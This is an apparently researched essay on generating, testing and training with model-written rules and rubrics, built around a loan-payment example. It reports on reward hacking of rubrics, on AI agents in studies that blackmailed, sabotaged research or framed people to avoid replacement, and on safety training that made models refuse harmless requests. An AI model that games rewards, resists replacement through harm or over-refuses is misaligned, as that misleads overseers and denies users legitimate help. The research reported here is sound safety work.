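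Vagueness is also fairly easy to measure by comparing several judges' verdicts under the same rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) points out that judges should reach similar verdicts under a precise rule but may disagree under one such as "I aim to be a good and respectful model". If three judges disagree about which loan answers follow a rule, the target model probably can't follow it consistently.

### Duplicates, conflicts and rules that change nothing

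MAC's loop can add a rule that an earlier rule already covers. For finance documents, the 7B model's first rule was to mark dates, times, monetary values and names, and its second was to mark names.

In a prompt, a duplicate mostly wastes space. In a rubric, it gives one consideration extra weight. Shen and colleagues explain the cost with an upper bound on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong answer:

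P(wrong) ≤ exp( −½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw) )

Here w holds the criteria's weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ measures how much their errors vary together. A larger fraction makes the bound on mistakes lower. If the criteria are equally informative and have equal weights, using m criteria instead of one multiplies the fraction by m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Four independent criteria multiply it by 4, but four with a correlation of 0.5 multiply it by only 1.6. Four copies of the same criterion have a correlation of 1, so they leave the fraction unchanged.

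Shen and colleagues have a model remove overlapping criteria, then give less weight to those whose scores rise and fall together. GPT-4o agreed with 71.2 per cent of about 10,200 human preferences when the criteria had equal weights, and with 73.7 per cent under this weighting. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead has a model write criteria from several roles and deletes only exact duplicates, because a model that merges similar criteria may introduce its own bias, and agreement between roles may show that a point is important. The second reason would be more persuasive if the roles were different people, since one model playing several roles can repeat the same mistake in each.

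Conflicts are harder to find because each rule may look sensible alone. "Ask for any missing figure" and "give an estimate when the user wants one" conflict when someone asks roughly what a loan will cost. The developer can write prompts to which both rules apply and see what the target does. The developer can then rank the rules, as Kumar and colleagues did in their best constitution, or combine them into one, such as "if the user wants an estimate, give payments at two or three interest rates and label them as examples." Thareja and colleagues warn that a new rule may also spoil previously correct answers, so the developer should rerun the old test questions after every change.

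A criterion that every answer to a prompt satisfies doesn't change how the answers rank. If it is worth 3 points, every score rises by 3. It also has no effect on reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the average for its prompt, because the average rises by 3 too. Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy into narrower ones. Deleting all criteria that every answer satisfies would be a mistake, because the target may start breaking them during training. For example, it may never invent a lender's name now but start doing so later, and a criterion against it would then matter. Such criteria can stay in a separate set of checks.

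In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) test each criterion on five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. They remove the criterion if the weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the strong model's, or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. This pruning cut the average rubric from 31.0 to 26.7 criteria, and the rubrics' correlation with experts' rankings of answers rose slightly, from 0.395 to 0.408.

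The method assumes that the strong model's answers are better on each point, which isn't always true. Suppose one of the strong model's five answers includes a request for the interest rate, compared with one of the weak model's three. The difference is 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13, so the system deletes the criterion even though the loan model needs it.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A rubric can rank ordinary answers correctly and still give full marks to a bad answer that nobody has written yet. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model look for such answers before training starts, so that the model being trained has fewer loopholes to exploit. Their system, RubricArmor, improves each rubric by prompting models in different roles, without training a model to write the rules.

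Suppose the loan rubric checks only that an answer asks for the rate and doesn't state a payment as certain. An attacker might write, "What rate has the lender offered? Whatever it is, you will repay $200,000 in total." This passes both criteria, although the user will also owe interest. A second model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves. It repeats this for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no change.

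Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time on average, and the repaired ones 77.1 per cent. The average was 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but wasn't deliberately bad. Most of the benefit therefore depends on having a deliberately bad answer that satisfies the rubric. The repairs added few criteria, raising the average on one benchmark from 4.36 to 4.66.

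The acceptance test still requires only that a bad answer fail, and doesn't rescore any good answers. A clumsy repair, such as "does not mention the total repaid", would catch the attack but also penalise a correct explanation of the total cost. The reviewing model might notice this, but rescoring a few answers that people have already approved would be a more reliable check.

### Training the rule-writer

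A model trained to write rules doesn't necessarily write better ones than a capable model that is only prompted. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, three 8-billion-parameter models trained to write rubrics averaged between 63.9 and 68.5 per cent, while Gemini's untested rubrics averaged 70.1. The trained models probably started out weaker than Gemini, so their lower scores don't show that training failed.

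Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rule-writer and the target together. Both start from the same small Qwen3 model, and each has its own set of added weights. At every step, the target writes several answers to a medical question, the rule-writer produces several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer by each rubric. The target's reward is its average score. The rule-writer's reward has four equal parts:

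- discrimination, the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives to the answers;
- diversity, the average difference in meaning between its criteria;
- alignment, a judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric by physicians;
- constructiveness, the improvement in the answers, measured by the physicians' rubric, after the target revises them using the new one.

The first part rewards a rubric for giving answers different scores, whether or not the better answers score higher. Suppose two of four loan answers ask for the rate and the other two guess it. The criterion "asks for the rate" gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, while "states a monthly payment" gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so both criteria earn the same reward. Only the parts that use the physicians' rubrics can distinguish the good criterion from the bad one.

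On 1,000 hard HealthBench cases, the 4-billion-parameter target model scored 22.5 per cent of the available points before training and 36.6 per cent afterwards. Training it on the physicians' fixed rubrics instead gave 27.8 per cent. With 8 billion parameters the gap was smaller, at 42.3 per cent against 38.3 per cent for fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once.

They also tried a version without the physicians' rubrics. It drops the alignment reward and measures constructiveness with the generated rubric, so a rubric that rewards stating a payment would get credit for getting the target model to state one. The 4-billion-parameter target still reached 34.0 per cent on HealthBench, but its score on another set of medical questions fell from 56.0 to 41.7 per cent, and it became worse at following detailed instructions. Training on the physicians' fixed rubrics caused similar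 losses, so the lack of physicians' rubrics may not be the only cause.

The trained rule-writers did less well when tested apart from the target model. On RubricBench, a deliberately difficult set of answer pairs where guessing would score about 50 per cent, the smaller one's rubrics identified the preferred answer 51.9 per cent of the time, up from 48.9, and the larger one's 52.4 per cent, up from 50.0. The rule-writer helped train this particular target but had learned little about judging answers in general.

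### Where people should review the rules

Automatic tests can show that a rule raises a score, but people have to decide whether the score measures what they want. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. The best time for this review is after automatic tests have removed the obvious failures and before training begins. The rules should be reviewed again whenever they change substantially. The reviewer should see each rule beside answers it improved and answers it made worse. In the tagging example, this comparison would show which private phrase the new rule had lost.

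*APTER* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that audits rubrics using three verdicts: keep, modify and delete. These verdicts would also suit a human reviewer. For example, the reviewer can keep "Asks for the missing interest rate" but would need to split "Asks for the rate and explains fees", because an answer may do one and not the other. The reviewer can delete "Is clear and useful" because it is too generic to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

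*Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that the same choice can fit conflicting reasons, so a reviewer should also check whether a rule drawn from preferences gives the real reason for them. Other faults, such as awarding points for bad behaviour or leaving out an exception, are visible in the rule's wording. Rules about contested values, such as whether to help a tobacco company with its business plan, need the most attention, and someone with the authority to decide such questions should read them.

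MAC's constitutions averaged nine rules, which one person can check closely. Nobody can do the same for thousands of rubrics, each written for a different prompt, but a random sample can expose common faults. If 5 per cent of the rubrics have a particular fault, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). When the same fault turns up several times, the reviewer should correct the proposer's instructions and generate all the rubrics again, because fixing only the sampled ones would leave the fault in the others.

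## Training or prompting the weaker model to follow the rules

Once people have reviewed the rules, the developer has to get the target model to follow them. Putting the rules in the prompt takes the fewest resources, and reinforcement learning usually takes the most.

| Route | What the developer does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Adds the rules to every request | A longer prompt each time | The model overlooks a rule or applies it too widely |
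| Revision after a first answer | Has the model check its answer against the rules and rewrite it | Several times as much text per reply | The model doesn't notice its own mistake |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | Trains the model to reproduce the rewrites | A few thousand good rewrites | The model copies the look of a compliant answer |
| Preference training | Has a judge choose between two answers under the rules, then trains on the choices | Two answers and a judgment per pair | The two answers barely differ on the rule |
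| Reinforcement learning on rubric scores | Has a judge score fresh answers throughout training | A very large number of judgments | The model collects the easy points |

One of the fine-tuning runs described below used 1,664 answers, while one of the reinforcement-learning runs generated and scored 153,600.

### Rules in the prompt, and a second look

A model with rules in its prompt has to apply all of them while it writes, and it often misses one. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models check their answers afterwards, using one model for every step and no training:

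1. The model answers with all the principles in its prompt.
2. It rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and then a revised answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The researchers chose principles that the models' makers were unlikely to have trained them on, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. They wrote twelve for one set of 500 red-team prompts and ten for another. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives the average percentage of answers that broke a principle:

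| Model | Twelve principles: prompt only | Twelve principles: after revision | Ten principles: prompt only | Ten principles: after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Claude Haiku 3.5 broke the twelve principles almost half the time but corrected most of these failures when it reviewed its answers, so it evidently could have followed them. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at spotting violations than at avoiding them. The method depends on the model spotting its own violations, because an answer that it wrongly rates 4 is never revised.

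Checking and revising took about five times as many tokens as answering with the twelve principles in the prompt. The extra tokens bring little improvement on rules the model already follows. With a constitution that asked only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, checking and revising reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violations from 0.27 to 0.20 per cent and used 3.7 times as many tokens.

### Training on the revisions

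The revised answers can also serve as training data, which removes the extra computation for each reply. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of them and tested it without principles in its prompt. Its average rating rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, about as high as the full procedure achieved. Preference training on 1,364 pairs, each a first answer and its revision, reached only 1.70.

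I would not read this as a verdict on preference training.

The model had apparently written even the rejected answers with the principles in its prompt. In the main experiment, first answers written this way averaged 4.55, and revisions averaged 4.65. Pairs this similar show little of the difference between following the principles and ignoring them. The researchers also used a much lower learning rate for preference training. A better pair for the loan rule would contrast "What rate has the lender offered?" with "$1,169" rather than with a slightly clumsier request for the rate.

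Fine-tuning had a drawback too, because the fine-tuned models could produce worse results than an ordinary model in the check-and-revise procedure. Bell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to name the principles and imitate the structure of good answers, so they approved their own answers even when those answers didn't comply.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, compared several routes using the same kind of written safety policy. One of them, self-distillation, uses two copies of the target model, only one of which has the policy in its prompt. The copy without the policy writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the copy that can see the policy. The loss is

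L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, C, y₍<t₎) )

where C is the policy, x the request and y₍<t₎ the answer so far. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Method | Harmful requests and attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests fully answered | Accuracy on knowledge, science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
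| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the policy | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| Self-distillation | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

Every method made the model refuse more harmless requests. Fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on one mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4 per cent. A stronger model had written the training answers, so this loss may come from copying another model's text and might be smaller if the target model were trained on its own revisions. The prompt alone worked much better on the 14-billion-parameter version, where it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.9 to 7.5 per cent.

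Self-distillation looks like the best choice here, but these tests could easily miss a decline in answer quality. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same technique on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. Its score on one safety benchmark rose from 68.6 to 99.5 per cent, but its answers won only 25 per cent of direct comparisons with the original model's for helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The teaching copy, which had the constitution in its prompt, wrote short, cautious answers, and the trained copy learned to do the same. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they were abusive, but the trained model began by refusing. Wen and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the teaching copy on a mixture of constitution-guided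 and ordinary informative answers.

### Training a model to follow rules it has never seen

A model fine-tuned on a fixed set of rules has to be retrained whenever the rules change. SAMI avoided this by training a model to follow whichever rules were in its prompt. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, pursue the same goal by training models to do the checking and revising themselves.

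The researchers used 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems for training and 16 others for testing. Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random, so memorising one list would not help. The target model wrote a first answer. GPT-4.1 then wrote an assessment of it, a decision to keep or revise it and, where needed, a revision. Fine-tuning on these sequences taught the target model the format.

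Reinforcement learning then improved the content. A judge compared the target's first answer with the untrained model's answer, and the target's revision with its first answer. Without the first comparison, the target could earn rewards by writing a bad first answer and then repairing it. Outputs longer than 512 tokens received a small penalty.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the unseen principles, the trained models had win rates of 82.5 to 94.7 per cent against the original models with the same principles in their prompts, and 66.8 to 86.9 per cent against the prompted check-and-revise procedure. Human majorities preferred the trained model in 85.3 per cent of the comparisons they judged, while Claude preferred it in 91.3 per cent, so the win rates may be slightly too high.

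Part of the improvement came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90 per cent of their answers, while some of the prompted ones revised as few as 21 per cent. When Bell and colleagues counted only cases where both the trained and prompted versions had revised, the win rate for the trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell from 66.8 to 55.0 per cent, barely distinguishable from a tie. The trained Tulu model still won 82.9 per cent of the time, so it had clearly learned to revise better. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long, but the win rates hardly changed when the researchers counted only cases where the trained model's answer was shorter.

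The 16 test principles came from the same collections as the training principles. Principles from finance and medicine were a harder test, and results on them varied more. Tulu won 82.4 per cent of the finance comparisons against simple prompting, but Mistral won only 51.5 per cent. The researchers also trained an Olmo model by Constitutional AI and put the principles in its prompt. The new method beat that model in 77.1 per cent of comparisons on unseen general principles and 59.0 per cent in finance.

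A strong judge helped but wasn't essential. Tulu's win rate against simple prompting was 78.2 per cent after fine-tuning alone, 89.2 after reinforcement learning with the original Tulu as judge, and 94.7 with a stronger judge. Using the original Tulu as judge therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from using the stronger one, though only after GPT-4.1 had shown Tulu how to write critiques.

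### Turning a rubric into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer. Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum described earlier by the total weight, which gives the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the loan question might be:

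| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing interest rate | 1.0 |
| Explains that the payment depends on the rate | 0.7 |
| Mentions that fees can raise the total | 0.3 |
| Does not invent an offer from a lender | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the 0.7 criterion scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. One that guesses a rate of 5 per cent misses only the essential criterion and still scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. The bare reply "What rate has the lender offered?" meets only the first and last criteria, but it also scores 0.66. Training would reward the guess and the question equally, although only the question avoids misleading the user.

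*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this problem in medical training. After reinforcement learning on a weighted sum, Qwen3-4B's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required that advice to seek care not be buried in text.

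The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the answers by 42 per cent did not change the physicians' score, so excess length was not the main problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same data collection raised both scores, so it worked better here than the more resource-intensive method.

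A hard requirement stops other criteria from making up for a failure. If H is the set of hard requirements, the reward becomes

r_hard(x, y) = r(x, y) · Πⱼ∈H cⱼ

An answer that fails any hard requirement scores zero. If asking for the rate is a hard requirement, the guess drops from 0.66 to 0, while the answer that omits the explanation keeps its 0.76. Raising the weight of the essential criterion to 10 instead would still give the guess 1.9/11.9 = 0.16. *CARE* (2026) uses this kind of veto for rules against gaming the reward. For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter veto that also gives zero to an answer that only partly meets two essential criteria.

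Hard requirements can leave the target with nothing to learn from. If all of its answers to a prompt guess the rate, they all score zero, and a method that compares answers with their average has nothing to reinforce. The target may need some fine-tuning first so that it sometimes asks instead of guessing. Hard requirements also make the judge's mistakes more damaging. If there are five and the judge is right about each one 95 per cent of the time, independently, a perfect answer has only a 77 per cent chance of avoiding a zero. It makes sense to reserve hard requirements for one or two faults that nothing else in the answer can make up for.

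*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a compromise that groups related criteria and gives points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' score recovered from 26.0 to 36.8 without any loss on the detailed criteria, but stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge give one mark for the whole list is much simpler and recovered nearly as much.

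### Critiques as a training signal

A reward applies to a whole answer, even when the mistake is in one line. A critique can say which line. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses critiques to improve a form of distillation in which the student, or target model, writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher assesses every token. The signal for each token is

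Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | hₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the problem and the solution so far, π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write it.

This works badly after the student has made a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue from it. On mathematics problems that the teacher could usually solve, it was right 82 per cent of the time from the start, but only 29 per cent when continuing from late in a student's wrong solution. Half of its failures then ended in the student's own wrong answer. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list the student's errors, 73 to 81 per cent of those it listed were real, even where it was bad at continuing. The method takes advantage of this:

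1. The student solves a problem, and a program checks the final answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the solution beside the reference answer and lists the errors, with a short fix for each.
3. The student keeps its text up to the paragraph with the last error and rewrites the rest with the critique and reference answer in view.
4. The teacher assesses the rewrite with the same feedback in view. Training then raises or lowers the student's probabilities for that text without the feedback in its prompt, so it learns to recover from errors unaided.

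With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 54.7 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 per cent under ordinary distillation. A 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 38.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent.

When the larger student was given only the reference answer, with no critique, its average fell to 48.7, below ordinary distillation. The researchers think it learned to state the given answer without correcting its reasoning. Suppose a user gives a rate of 7 per cent, but the small model calculates with 5. If the model is then given only the correct payment of $1,414, it can change the last line and leave the wrong rate in the calculation. The critique "You used 5 per cent, but the user said 7" identifies the step to change. STaPLe avoided this problem by hiding the reference while the model rewrote its answer.

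When generic feedback replaced both the critique and the answer, the student still reached 53.1, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on knowing what was wrong. The method needs answers that a program can check.

### Why a model may still break the rule

A target model that still breaks a rule after training or prompting may have misread it, may be unable to carry it out, or may follow it only in familiar settings. These failures need different remedies, so the developer should find out which one occurred before generating more training data.

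The developer can check for misreading by showing the target some answers and asking which ones follow the rule. For example, a model might read "ask for any missing figure" as an instruction to confirm figures the user has already given. Explaining the reason for a rule can help prevent misreading. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a set of rules and then on examples of following them. In tests where an AI agent learned that it might be replaced, some models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such misuse was 20 per cent with five rules alone, 12 per cent with more detailed subrules and 2 per cent with explanations of about the same length as the subrules. A proposer could therefore write a reason beside each rule, such as "because the user cannot tell that the rate is a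 guess".

If the target identifies violations correctly but can't write a compliant answer even when shown the rule, the rule probably requires an ability it lacks. ITERALIGN's instruction to double-check calculations is one such rule. More examples of the rule may do little good, and a calculator or a larger target model would help more. The form of the help also matters. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter student got a better training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from larger teachers, while on one task a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned more from an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

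A model that follows the rule only in familiar settings is harder to catch, because it passes any test that resembles its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. Most of its training in good conduct had been ordinary chat, whereas in these tests it acted on its own through tools such as email.

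The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets of answers, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

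Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a different set of examples, in which users face ethical dilemmas and ask Claude for advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, while matching that result with near-copies took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of behaviour.

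Claude wrote these examples from sections of Anthropic's constitution. It drafted each answer, then compared it with the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better. A model trained on the unrevised answers misbehaved in 19 per cent of the dilemmas, so most of the benefit depended on the rewriting, which is much like the revision step in *Reflect*. The rewrites may have improved the answers in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

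For the loan rule, a comparable test would leave out a figure in a setting where none was missing during training. For example, the developer could have the model fill in a spreadsheet on its own, with the interest-rate cell empty and nobody to ask. If the model enters 5 per cent and carries on, it has learned to ask for missing figures in chat but not to avoid guessing.

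## What model-written rules leave out

A target model can follow every rule it was given and still answer badly because the proposer left out the rule that mattered. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much such omissions reduce a model's accuracy when it judges answers by a rubric. They did not train any models on the rules. They took 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and tested whether the judge model would make the same choice. Most of the prompts are about chat, coding, or science and mathematics, and 7 per cent are about safety.

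For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria. Seven models then judged each pair of answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the models agreed with people's choices, where guessing would score about 50.

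| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

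Extra computation didn't close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 per cent with four sampled rubrics and 46.8 with 32, and repeatedly revising a rubric lowered the model's score from 46.7 to 45.7. Neither method changed Gemini-3-Flash's score much. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4 per cent with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0 with a full rubric of its own.

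### Rubrics that pick the wrong answer

In one case, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". No program of reasonable size could do that. The human-written rubric requires the answer to admit this and define which queries it supports. The model-written rubric requires particular software libraries and code that handles "all cases", so it favors a partial converter that claims to be complete over an answer that explains the problem and offers a limited converter.

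In a case similar to the loan question, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. If the user means a deposit left to grow, 3 per cent a year gives about 291,000 and 5 per cent about 519,000. The human rubric requires the answer to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it instead of calculating with a guess. The model's rubric checks only whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the answer assumes, so it fails an answer that asks for the rate and passes one that assumes 3 per cent.

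The worst results were on safety. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with people on 25.3 per cent of the safety pairs when it used its own rubrics, and on 91.3 per cent when it used human rubrics. A score that far below 50 per cent means the model's rubrics consistently favoured the wrong answer. When a user asked for a graphic, fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body, the model's rubric required sensory detail and had no criterion for refusing. There are only about 80 safety pairs, though, and the score depends heavily on the instructions the model is given for writing rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same model list likely failures before writing its criteria, and it scored 50.0 per cent. They also changed the judging prompt, so the better instructions may not explain the whole difference.

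### How far to trust the gap

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. They kept a pair if the prompt had several requirements, if the rejected answer looked better (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if judge models made two or more reasoning errors. That is why DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8 per cent without a rubric, well below guessing. The gap of 22 to 28 points therefore applies to misleading cases and can't be used to estimate how often models would misjudge ordinary answers.

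The gap is smaller in some other settings. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics written from reference answers trained a medical model about as well as physicians' rubrics did. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested a judge on pairs of medical answers from HealthBench. The judge scored the good answer above the bad one in 40.0 per cent of pairs with rubrics written from the prompt alone and in 56.1 per cent with the physicians' rubrics, a gap of 16 points.

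Zhang and colleagues also compared model-written criteria with human ones. Five published methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria. The best, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people chose. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria these methods produced matched nothing in the human rubric, a share the paper calls the "hallucination rate".

The term "hallucination" is misleading because a criterion counted as a match only if it accepted and rejected essentially the same answers as a human one. If the human rubric for the loan question had only "asks for the missing rate", a model-written criterion such as "explains that the payment depends on the rate" would count as a hallucination. Most of the unmatched criteria were probably sensible. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant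 or invented requirements, to 17.9 per cent of the model-written criteria and 10.1 per cent of the human ones.

The model-written criteria that didn't match the human ones may even have been useful. Deng and colleagues tested one method whose criteria matched the human rubrics less well than criteria written from the prompt alone, but its rubrics picked the better answer more often (50.9 per cent against 47.1). The low recall is harder to dismiss, because the human criteria that the models missed were evidently the ones that separated better answers from worse ones.

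In the main comparison, each model judged with rubrics it had written itself, so a poor score could come from bad rules or bad judging. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs as well. The people agreed with the original choices 92 per cent of the time when they used human rubrics, but only 61 per cent when they used Gemini's. Gemini itself agreed 83 per cent of the time with human rubrics and 54 per cent with its own. Because people also did much worse with Gemini's rubrics, the rules were the main problem.

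This still leaves out the case a developer is most likely to care about, in which a strong proposer writes rubrics for a weaker judge. Deng and colleagues came closer by keeping DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as the judge and changing the proposer. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the judge scored 45.5 per cent when the proposer was Qwen3.5-flash, 47.1 with Qwen3.7-flash and 54.9 with Qwen3.8-flash. Newer proposers helped, but the same judge scored 75.1 per cent with human rubrics.

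### Attempts to close it

The table compares several sources of rules on RubricBench. Deng and colleagues used 230 of its pairs and Sun and colleagues used all of them, so each score is best compared with the human-rubric score in the same row.

| Source of the rules | Accuracy (%) | Same judge with human rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-flash, prompt alone | 47.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.7-flash, with past human rubrics | 53.3 | 75.1 |
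| Qwen3.8-flash, prompt alone | 54.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.8-flash, with past human rubrics | 55.9 | 75.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt alone | 59.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, from people's preferences | 82.8 | 83.1 |

The rows with past human rubrics come from RubricDuo, Deng and colleagues' system. It looks for old criteria that test the same requirement, even when the topic is different. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The rubric for another hotel request might supply the wrong limit, $300 a night, while one for a restaurant booking might supply a criterion this request needs, that the total must include compulsory charges. Using past rubrics closed 22 per cent of the gap with Qwen3.7-flash. With the newer proposer, it added only one point, well within the error for 230 pairs.

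The last row is the striking one. Sun and colleagues started with about 36,600 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-OSS-120B read each pair and proposed rules that the preferred answer satisfied better. The system, called SVR, then learned how much weight each rule should have and which rules suit which prompts. It compares answers a and b to prompt x by

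F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

where zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on rule i (positive if it favours a), wᵢ is the rule's general weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. If F is positive, a wins. The researchers next picked out the pairs that the system got wrong or only just got right. For these, GPT-OSS-120B wrote plausible but worse answers, and then more rules to catch them. After three rounds there were 1,024 rules, of which the system uses six for each prompt.

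The weights mattered more than anything else the researchers tested. When the six chosen rules counted equally, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent, about 5 points above rubrics written from the prompt alone. As with the earlier loan rubric, an answer that guesses the rate can make up the lost points on less important criteria, even when the rubric includes the right rule.

The rules also worked for weaker judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.3 per cent with them and 51.8 with its own.

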